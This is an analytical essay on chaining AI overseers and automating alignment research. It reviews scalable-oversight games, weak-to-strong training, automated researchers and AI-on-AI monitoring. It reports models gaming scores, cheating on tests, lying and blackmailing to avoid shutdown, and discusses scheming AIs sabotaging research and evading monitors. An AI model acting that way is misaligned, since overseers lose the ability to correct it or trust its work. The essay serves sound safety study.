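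A *k* below 1 does not guarantee safety. If *k* is 0.99 and *d* is one percentage point, the error settles at 100%. Even a 2% error is too high if one missed change can be catastrophic.

The value of *k* may also depend on how large the error already is. A reviewer with few faults may find and fix most of them in its successor, while one with many faults may be unable or unwilling to. In that case, small errors would shrink from one generation to the next, but errors above some threshold would not.

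Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* describes a "Basin of Good Deference". An AI is in the basin if it is aligned, wise and competent enough to make its successors more so, without causing a catastrophe along the way. Redwood Research is fairly confident that something like this basin exists, but says it is unclear how it works or how easy it is to get into. Most of the discussion assumes that the first AIs aren't secretly working against people, which sets aside a large part of the difficulty.

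Getting into the basin may still not be enough, because repairs take time. If competitors are building more powerful AIs every month, an AI that needs a year to correct its successor will fall behind. Redwood Research calls the extra effort a tax, and says it could be negligible or ten times the effort spent on making the AI more capable. It judges, without experimental evidence, that AIs given a good start have perhaps a more than 90% chance of managing with a small or moderate lead, such as a month.

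### What decides whether errors grow

The value of *k* depends partly on copying. For example, a successor may learn to overlook the same timing errors as the reviewer whose verdicts trained it. Training can also push *k* above 1 by rewarding whatever the reviewer wrongly approves.

Evidence from outside the chain can help correct errors passed from one AI to the next. If engineers test each new reviewer on bugs that customers have found, or a proof checker rejects its false proofs, the reviewer can learn that its teacher was wrong. The reviewer's motives also matter, because one that makes honest mistakes can help people look for them, while one that has acquired a different goal has no reason to treat that goal as a mistake.

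Yudkowsky pressed the point about outside evidence in the discussion of *How might we safely pass the buck to AI*. He imagined a foundation that wrongly believes powerful AI is decades away. Whenever it holds an essay contest to find its own mistakes, its judges give the prize to someone who reassures it. He asked how the foundation could use those judges to train an AI that tells it the truth.

The post's author answered with a chain of AIs. People train an AI to simulate a top researcher working for three months. That AI creates another that can work for six months, which creates one that can work for twelve, and so on. Each AI has to deal only with a successor slightly different from itself. Twelve doublings take the chain from three months to about a thousand years of work, so Wentworth's hundred links may be far too many. If each step has a 99% chance of success, all twelve succeed about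 89% of the time.

The author accepted that errors might compound if nobody watched for them, but hoped that faithful simulations would do so. The simulations could create a varied group of successors that fail in slightly different ways, so each could notice and repair faults in the others.

One critic objected that several researchers with three months each can't always replace one researcher with six months, because some work has to happen in order. The author conceded that the scheme was an illustration and probably a poor way to proceed. The author thought people would more likely train AIs somewhat smarter than themselves on tasks with checkable answers, and that those AIs would train their successors in much the same way. The critic replied that this depends on good performance on checkable tasks carrying over to alignment research, which people can't check. This seems to be the main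 disagreement. Each generation of AIs could make fewer errors on mathematics problems but more errors in judging whether its successors are safe.

Another objection was that the plan resembled people with an IQ of 60 controlling people with an IQ of 80, who control people with an IQ of 100, and so on until the first group is supposedly in charge of a government. The author agreed that nobody at the start could control the AIs at the end. People would be relying on trust, which the final AIs would be fully capable of betraying.

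### Overseers against stronger opponents

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to quantify such chains. They used Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players, in which a player rated 400 points above an opponent should win about ten games out of eleven. They measured a model's general ability by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers.

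Models then played four games against each other in which an opponent tried to defeat an overseer. The researchers used the results to give every model one rating as an overseer and another as an opponent. They expected each rating to stay flat until a model was capable enough to play, then rise with general ability, and level off once further ability gave no advantage.

The last column shows the estimated chance that oversight succeeds when the AI at the end of the chain is 400 points more capable than the first overseer.

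| Game | The overseer's task | As models become more capable | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | five players try to find the one secret enemy among them | both sides improve, overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | a judge picks the right side after two AIs argue | judges improve, debaters don't | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | find a fault that another AI has hidden in a program | opponents improve faster | 10.0% |
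| Wargames | stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | overseers improve, escaping AIs barely do | 9.4% |

The figure for debate looks much better than the others, but a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. The success rates fall further for larger gaps. More capable models hid more faults that worked, but those faults were no more likely to get past the overseer, so this result is more encouraging than its row in the table suggests.

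The researchers told the stronger AI to win, so these figures describe what happens when it is already an enemy. They don't mean that a chain of policemen would fail nine times out of ten, because the policemen's supporters hope that training will keep the stronger AI from becoming an enemy. But the games suggest that if the training has failed, an overseer can't rely on catching a much more capable successor.

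Engels and colleagues also worked out how many steps a chain should have. At each step, the overseer plays a game against an AI somewhat more capable than itself. If the overseer wins, that AI becomes the next overseer. Adding steps makes each game easier for the overseer but increases the number of games, and the chain succeeds only if the overseers win all of them.

Their formula shows when each side of the argument about the hundred links is right. Suppose overseers in a game beat equally capable opponents 99% of the time. Suppose also that both ratings rise point for point with general ability, and that the final AI is 800 points more capable than the first overseer. Overseeing it in one jump succeeds 50% of the time. Five steps succeed 88% of the time, but 100 steps succeed only 35% of the time, because a risk of roughly 1% at each step adds up. If overseers have no advantage over equals,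 a single jump succeeds 1% of the time and extra steps lower the odds further.

So a chain can only multiply an advantage that overseers already have. In three of the researchers' games, Mafia, Debate and Wargames, the best number of steps grew with the capability gap. In another, Backdoor Code, two steps were best for a certain range of gaps, and one step was best for larger gaps.

The formula doesn't allow for repair, because one lost game ends the chain. It also assumes that the games are independent, and the researchers warn that dependence between real steps could make errors compound or fade. The games were simple, and the models date from early 2025 or earlier.

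Developers would also have to keep succeeding after the first chain. If they repeat the process every year with a 10% chance each time of permanently losing control, they have even odds of keeping control for about 6.6 years. With a 1% chance, this rises to about 69 years.

### Weak teachers and strong students

A different line of research examines what a capable model learns from a less capable teacher when the two are not competing. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) started this work at OpenAI, using a small model to stand in for people and a large one to stand in for an AI more capable than people.

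They trained the small model, the teacher, on correct answers and had it answer new questions. Then they trained the large model, the student, on the teacher's answers, including the mistakes. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the copy trained on correct answers scores 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap between 60% and 90%. They called this fraction the performance gap recovered.

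Students almost always did better than their teachers. On 22 sets of language questions, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when a model at the level of GPT-2 taught it. Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers, even when the teacher disagreed, raised the figure to nearly 80%.

The results were worse on other tasks. On chess puzzles, students trained by teachers close to their own level recovered more than 40% of the gap, but those trained by the weakest teachers recovered almost none of it. In predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people would prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%.

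The share of the gap that a student recovers is a rough guide to *k* when the teacher's mistakes are unintentional. A student that recovers half of the gap keeps about half of the shortfall, which corresponds to a *k* of about 0.5, while one that recovers a tenth has a *k* of about 0.9. The worst result was on predicting people's preferences, the task most like an overseer's job.

Burns and colleagues also tried a short chain, with two models of intermediate size between the first teacher and the last student. In chess, small steps worked much better than large ones. The chain helped only a little on the language questions and not at all in predicting people's preferences.

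The stronger student models copied some of their weaker teachers' mistakes. When the gap in ability was large, a student often improved at first and then got worse as it learned to match the teacher more closely. Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, which is encouraging for oversight. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) later explained these limits mathematically. It traces them mainly to the teacher's weaknesses and to training that rewards agreement with the teacher, and advises against training the student for too long.

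The researchers warned that their set-up might be too easy in two ways. The large models had already read a lot of human writing about tasks like these, so the teacher only had to bring out abilities they already had. A superhuman AI's abilities may be harder to bring out because it won't have seen people use them. Such an AI will probably also be very good at predicting what people think, which would make human mistakes easier to copy than a small model's. The experiments measured accuracy, so they don't show what happens to a goal a teacher tries to pass on.

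### Longer chains and better filters

Later work has improved on these results, especially where some correct answers are available. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, trained a small network to read a teacher's internal activity and estimate whether the teacher's answer was right. Students then learned only from the answers with the highest estimates. In chess, about 95% of these answers were correct.

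In a chain built for chess puzzles, each student taught a larger one, from a model with 0.6 billion parameters up to one with 14 billion. Without the filter, the last student solved 39.1% of new puzzles, barely more than the 38.1% it solved when the smallest model taught it directly. With the filter, the chain reached 48.2%, compared with 44.1% for direct teaching. The chain's advantage came mainly from removing errors at each step.

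The filtered chain beat training on the same number of puzzles with correct answers, which gave 40.0%. Most of the advantage came from which puzzles the filter chose. It preferred easier ones, which helped the smaller students but doesn't explain the gains of the larger ones. A strong chess program also rated some of the teacher's moves as better than the answer key's, even though the key marked them as wrong.

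This is good evidence that *k* can be below 1 over several generations. But the filter had to learn from puzzles with known answers. It worked on new question sets of the same kind but did worse when the form of the task changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. A bank could train such a filter on old bugs, but nobody has known answers about whether a more capable successor is safe.

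Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, studied what separates useful learning from memorising. They trained models with few examples, with partly wrong rewards, or with substitutes for correct answers. Models that learned something general improved slowly, and their scores in training and on other tests rose together. Models whose training scores quickly reached their maximum had mostly memorised. A small Llama model that had failed in all three situations succeeded in them when it was first trained on written-out reasoning and more text about the subject. So *k* probably depends on how well developers prepare the student as well as on how good the teacher is.

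### AIs that look for better ways to teach

In April 2026 AI agents made far more progress on weak-to-strong training than people had. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Their colleagues included Jan Leike, who had helped set OpenAI's goal of automating alignment research. The task was again to predict which of two chat answers people would prefer, on which earlier results had been poor.

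Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting four known methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% in five days, for about $18,000. They did best when each started from a different vague suggestion, since otherwise they soon settled on similar ideas.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that, on other tasks, the best method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. The second best recovered 75% in mathematics but made the coding results worse. When the researchers tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, they found no significant improvement. They suspected that their simple way of scoring answers was part of the reason.

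The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. In mathematics, for example, one agent ignored the teacher and picked the most common answer, which was usually right. Wen and colleagues did not predict any of these tricks, but they were able to detect and disqualify them because they knew the correct answers and could still understand the agents' methods. They expect later AIs may produce methods that are much harder to check.

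This supports the case for AI overseers, because AI agents found better ways for a weak model to train a strong one. But the agents could check each idea against a score based on correct answers. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes a later project in which Claude trained other models to do better on public tests for failures such as deception. That project is closer to the plan's final stages, and the tests had to serve as the outside standard. A fault that the tests don't measure could pass to the next model unnoticed.

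### The first policeman

A *k* below 1 helps little if the first AI only pretends to be aligned, because it may use its role to protect its goal. Anthropic hopes to prevent this with many largely independent checks, including inspecting a model's internal workings, trying to provoke bad behaviour and monitoring the model soon after release. Each check might catch early misalignment so that developers could correct it. The company says on its Alignment Science blog that, even without further breakthroughs, such work could almost eliminate the risk of unknowingly giving misaligned AIs of roughly human-expert level the chance to cause severe harm.

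A critic in the discussion of *How might we safely pass the buck to AI* was much less hopeful about correcting deceptive planning, arguing that developers who train it out of an AI mostly won't know whether they have removed the plan or only the signs of it. The post's author agreed that this is tricky and suggested checking the result with a detector that wasn't used in the training.

Comparing successive commercial models gives only a loose idea of how errors change from one generation to the next. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) measured how often attempts to get harmful answers succeeded. The rate rose by 8% for newer GPT models and 10% for newer Claude models, though Claude remained the safest family. It fell by 7% for Pixtral and 5% for Qwen. These results show that newer models aren't always safer, but they don't measure what one AI passes to another, because people and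 many other influences also shaped the models.

Developers could measure *k* more directly, at least for some faults. They could train a small reviewer to overlook timing errors, use it to help train a larger one, and repeat this for several generations while testing how many timing errors each reviewer misses. If the number falls, the chain corrects that fault. The result would be much weaker evidence about a fault that nobody knows how to test for, or about a reviewer that tries to preserve the fault in its successor.

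## Whether an AI can be useful enough to help and limited enough to trust

A spelling checker is safe to use at the bank, but it won't find the dangerous line among 6,000. An AI that understands the whole payment system might find the line, but it could also use that understanding to hide one. Critics of OpenAI's plan think the same problem applies to using AI for alignment research, because any assistant capable enough to be useful would itself need an overseer.

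Let *U* be the lowest level of ability at which AI can do enough alignment research to solve the problem, and *D* the lowest level at which a misaligned AI could cause a catastrophe. If *U* is below *D*, people can use AIs that are not yet very dangerous to do the research. If *U* is above *D*, they have to rely on a dangerous AI before they know how to make one trustworthy. OpenAI's researchers admitted in 2022 that they might be in this situation. People can raise *D* by restricting what the AI can do and lower *U* by doing more of the work themselves.

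### Leike's more modest goal

Leike wrote in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* that he used to picture a once-and-for-all solution to alignment. He had since come to think that people need only a "minimal viable product", an automated researcher that helps them make progress faster.

Such a system could do without much of what makes an AI dangerous. It needs little knowledge of biology, physics or human society, and if it starts out with that knowledge, developers could remove some of it through what Leike called "targeted brain damage". It doesn't need to use the internet, interact with many people or run arbitrary code. People can set its goals and keep its tasks short. It also needs no lasting memory, because developers can train it on some of the information it needs and supply the rest with each task. Leike thought each of these limits would make it noticeably easier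 to align than an AI that acts in the world like a chief executive.

He expected the limits to add some safety for a while, but not to hold a very intelligent system that wanted to break out. He also saw a risk in this narrow job itself, because the research would shape the next generation of AI and a misaligned system doing it could use it to gain power over people. Cutting off the system's internet access doesn't stop people from reading a flawed training method it proposes, liking it and adopting it.

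Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, have a different objection. They think good alignment research requires "consequentialist reasoning", working out what actions would lead to a goal and finding new routes when the obvious ones fail. Without it, a researcher will miss ways in which a smart AI might seek power. But this skill is very general, so an AI that can get around an obstacle in a research problem might also use it to get around its safeguards.

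Leike replied that trying to model the thoughts of a much smarter system is "pretty hopeless" anyway, and that people can learn more from what its training rewards. He granted that this approach misses any goal the AI picks up that its training never rewarded. He also thought that a much weaker system could clearly help with his team's kind of research, and that they could settle the question by building one. His example was a theorem prover whose proofs an ordinary program can check.

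The theorem prover is both safe and useful, but it may not be useful enough. Somebody still has to decide which theorems are worth proving, and that takes the kind of planning the critics have in mind. Leike himself wrote that choosing better projects could make alignment research much more effective even if nobody automated anything else. He added that choosing projects was probably the task he would least like to entrust to a model whose alignment was in doubt.

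### Would doubling the research be enough?

In his 2022 conversation with Wentworth, the forecaster Eli Lifland disagreed with *Godzilla Strategies* and argued that people were already using small Godzillas. His example was BERT, a language model that ran on every Google search, because alignment researchers search Google all day. Lifland thought it fairly likely that AIs nobody needs to fear could supply at least half the productivity in alignment research. Wentworth thought a doubling of productivity wouldn't decide the outcome, because people would either solve alignment anyway or miss by a factor of more than ten.

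If AI does a share *f* of the work and people do the rest at their usual speed, output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *f*). Output doubles if AI does half the work, but it rises tenfold only if AI does 90%.

Wentworth's remarks were off the cuff, and he gave no argument for the factor of ten. Still, it makes sense that a doubling would seldom be decisive. Suppose alignment needs between a tenth and a thousand times the research people will manage alone, with each tenfold range equally likely. A doubling saves them only if the amount needed is between one and two times what they would manage, which has about a 7.5% chance of being true. For a tenfold gain, the chance is 25%. So Wentworth is right that a doubling probably wouldn't matter, but a 7.5% chance of averting a catastrophe is still worth a great deal.

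Lifland basically accepted the point about doubling but stayed fairly optimistic for other reasons. He thought safe AIs might do 90% of the work or more, though he gave this less than even odds. He also had less hope than Wentworth for plans that don't rely on AI. Wentworth agreed that their disagreement depended on how much safe AIs can help and how good the alternatives are.

Leike's rule of discarding whatever people can't rigorously evaluate limits how much AI can help, because people have to spend time checking. Let *c* be the time it takes to check a piece of research, as a fraction of the time it takes to do it, and let *a* be the share of the AI's work that passes. Then AI can multiply output by at most *a*/*c*. If checking takes a twentieth of the time and half of the work passes, the limit is tenfold. If only a tenth passes, the limit is twofold. People can always make an AI researcher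 look more useful by checking its work less carefully. The figures for NeurIPS reviewing would put the limit at almost twentyfold, though its reviewers barely agreed on which papers stood out.

Faster alignment research may also achieve nothing if the rest of AI research speeds up just as much. For example, suppose alignment needs 20 more years of work at today's pace and dangerous AI is 10 years away. If AI doubles the speed of alignment research alone, researchers finish just in time. If it doubles the speed of all AI research, dangerous AI arrives in 5 years, while alignment still needs 10.

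Leike took this objection seriously. His team spent most of its time on ordinary machine learning work, such as looking at data, writing code and training models, so an AI that could do this work could also help build more powerful AIs. He answered that other people would automate machine learning research anyway. Once AIs do the research, he argued, a company can strengthen its alignment work by giving it more chips, which is much easier than asking people to stop a project they're excited about. He expected developers to want to do this, since each would like its AI to be aligned with it. But developers would also like to stay ahead of their competitors, and they could use the same chips for that.

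### Superalignment and after

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to carry out the plan. Leike led it with Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. AXRP's *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview from that month, describes the goal as building a trustworthy human-level alignment researcher and using it to solve the rest of the problem within four years. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured as of that July. The team planned to deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether its methods would catch them, which is a sensible way to find out whether an overseer is failing.

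The team lasted less than a year. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to products. He then joined Anthropic. These events don't show whether the plan would have worked, because the team never built its automated researcher. But the team's trouble getting computing power counts against Leike's earlier hope that a company would readily move that power to alignment.

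In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike (2026) wrote that he was more optimistic about alignment than he had ever been and that the automated alignment researcher was "in sight". Early in 2025 he had been getting nervous. Models trained with much more reinforcement learning had begun to cheat on programming tests and lie, and most of them would blackmail people to avoid being shut down. By the end of that year, fairly simple changes to training had made new models much better behaved.

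The main evidence for this improvement comes from one AI examining another. An auditing AI puts the model in a tempting situation, such as an imminent shutdown that it could prevent by harming someone, and a separate AI judges what the model does. Leike called this very imperfect but the best measure available. People can still read and understand the transcripts, which helps. Once they can't, he wrote, improving a model would feel like raising its score on a test "that you can't look at and don't fully trust".

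At Anthropic, Claude was by then writing almost all of the research code, running standard experiments mostly by itself, and doing most of the transcript reading. In an informal poll around November 2025, managers of the company's alignment teams said they would give up 10% to 25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. By that measure, one researcher with the tools was worth about 1.1 to 1.3 researchers without them, well short of Lifland's doubling.

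Leike's team spent much of 2025 on what he calls hard fuzzy tasks, which have no clear way to tell a good answer from a bad one, but made little progress. Alignment research is one of these tasks. He thought the lack of progress might not matter much, because decisions that call for good research taste take up very little of his team's time. If people kept making those decisions, say 5% of the work, and AI did the rest, output could still rise twentyfold. AIs could also make up for poor taste by trying many ideas and repeating the most interesting experiments.

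One reader replied that nobody can separate the judgement from the rest of the work. An AI that writes the code for an experiment also decides what to plot and which patterns are worth mentioning. Someone who sees only the finished plot can't tell what the AI left out. People would have to look at nearly everything to check all these small decisions, and the twentyfold gain would disappear.

AI's research judgement seems to be improving. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a test of whether Claude could choose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

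### Is there a useful period before the dangerous one?

Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) is the most careful case for a plan like Leike's. Carlsmith, a philosopher, wrote it before he joined Anthropic. He expects that an AI able to take control from people could also do alignment research as well as the best human experts. If he is right, and if research at that level is enough, *U* is no higher than *D*, and somebody will probably have AIs that could do the work before anyone loses control.

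A reader doubted this, arguing that a million fast AIs with Stalin's abilities would probably be better at seizing power than at alignment research. The reader has a point, since people can be good at seizing power without being good at science. Carlsmith accepted that the reader might be right about AIs in some range of ability, but that wasn't the case he was most concerned with.

Carlsmith thinks people have "a real shot" at automating alignment research safely, but he sees many ways to fail. People may be unable to evaluate the research. The AIs may be scheming, and could sabotage the research or hold back their best work. Or people may not give it enough time, staff and computing power. He is most hopeful about research that people can test with experiments or mathematics, because science has a good record of judging such work. He is less hopeful about conceptual research, such as philosophy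 and attempts to predict the future, where people have little to go on except thinking about it and experts rarely agree. So he suggests automating the experimental work first and using it to improve the methods for overseeing the rest.

The experimental part now looks practical. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes the project in which Claude trained other models to do better on public safety tests. Automated researchers built from Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten kinds of bad behaviour. Each one searched the literature, proposed a training method and tried it on a model for about half an hour. The best of these methods did better than those of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. These best methods also worked on a test that the AIs hadn't used and on models up to 4.7 times as large.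 Starting from the human researchers' ideas didn't help the AIs.

Because a public test determined whether each fix worked, the results support Carlsmith's first step but provide little evidence about his second, in which the AIs would move on to problems that have no such test.

Another reader thought Carlsmith had underestimated how much ordinary science depends on conceptual work. The reader had found two figures for how long certain chemical messengers in the brain take to be reabsorbed, about 1 and 10 milliseconds. Repeating the experiments would only confirm both numbers. The reader's explanation was that the shorter time was really how long the chemical takes to clear the gap between two nerve cells. Carlsmith answered that once an AI suggests this explanation, people can test it. The reader agreed, but said people can't test an AI's report that a paper is missing nothing.

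*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated research could lead people to release a misaligned AI even if no AI sabotages the work. Training removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they are least likely to catch. AI mistakes may also look unlike the human mistakes that reviewers have learned to spot. And people can draw a false conclusion from correct results. Suppose ten reports each correctly find that a new model passed a safety test. If all ten tests overlook the same danger, a summary that treats the reports as independent evidence will greatly overstate the evidence that the model is safe.

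Wentworth had reached a similar view by 2025. In *The Case Against AI Control Research*, he argued that an early AI is more likely to cause disaster by giving people flawed alignment research that looks sound, which they then use to build a superintelligence, than by plotting against them. This argument doesn't depend on the AI being malicious, and it undermines much of Leike's list of limits. Taking away an AI's memory, internet access and long-term goals makes it harder for the AI to plot, but it doesn't help people notice that a proof is wrong.

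Yudkowsky and Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), think *U* is well above *D*. They accept that fairly weak AIs may help people understand what happens inside larger ones, but say that people could see a problem in an AI without knowing how to fix it. They argue that an AI no smarter than people would fail to solve alignment, as people have, and that nobody should build or trust an AI smart enough to succeed until someone has solved alignment.

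That argument is strong if alignment needs an insight beyond the best human minds, but much weaker if it mainly needs a lot of competent work, since ten thousand copies of a human-level researcher could do more than 800 years of work in a month. Leike takes the second view, arguing that if people could eventually work out how to align a superintelligence, a human-level AI could too. The book also seems to assume that an AI can't surpass people at something this hard without becoming too dangerous to use. But Fable found the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture after mathematicians had failed to, and it wasn't capable of taking over the world. Alignment may well require broader abilities than algebra does, but an AI can become more useful without becoming more dangerous.

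### How developers use AI now

Developers have given up several of the limits Leike described in 2022. The automated researchers that Chen and colleagues built are general-purpose models that search the literature and train other models. Presumably developers found that AIs with more freedom get more done.

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that companies publish how much of their research AI performs and how well they oversee it. According to company figures in a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude does most of a task from general instructions while people supervise. None of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous. The estimate depends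 on AI judgement, because Claude studied how the company carries out a sample of about 15,000 tasks, and a separate Claude model graded how far AI had taken them over.

METR, an outside evaluation group, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI. On the simplest reading, AI's help alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level. But different ways of analysing the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.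 In August, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic itself did not yet believe that AI had doubled the speed of its research.

So something close to Lifland's doubling may have arrived, but METR measured it in work on making models more capable. If alignment research has sped up by the same amount, it has not gained on capabilities research. Globaia reports that METR also found that most of the speedup comes from AI helping human researchers, and that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training a model. People therefore still have an important role for now, but they are struggling to keep up. The Decoder reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic, as one would expect if checking limits how much AI can help.

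AI now does most of the checking as well. One system at Anthropic examines its AI agents' actions before they take effect. In August it covered more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system reads records of finished work and flags about 100,000 a week for a closer look, and about 50 of those reach a person. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute says it is typical to use one frontier AI to monitor another, and warns that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

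Wentworth described an overseer whose failures nobody notices, and these arrangements fit that description better than anything OpenAI was doing in 2022. If the monitor gives a dangerous record too low a priority, no person will read it. Random checks wouldn't help much with rare dangers. If the monitor missed something serious in one record in 10,000, a person who read 50 random records a week would find one of these about every four years.

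Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that because of the uncertainty about alignment, "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". Recursive self-improvement means AI developing its own successors. The protection human oversight gives depends on whether the right 50 records reach a person each week. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations about as much access as its own risk teams have. These evaluators could test this by planting dangerous records among the real ones and counting how many a person reads.
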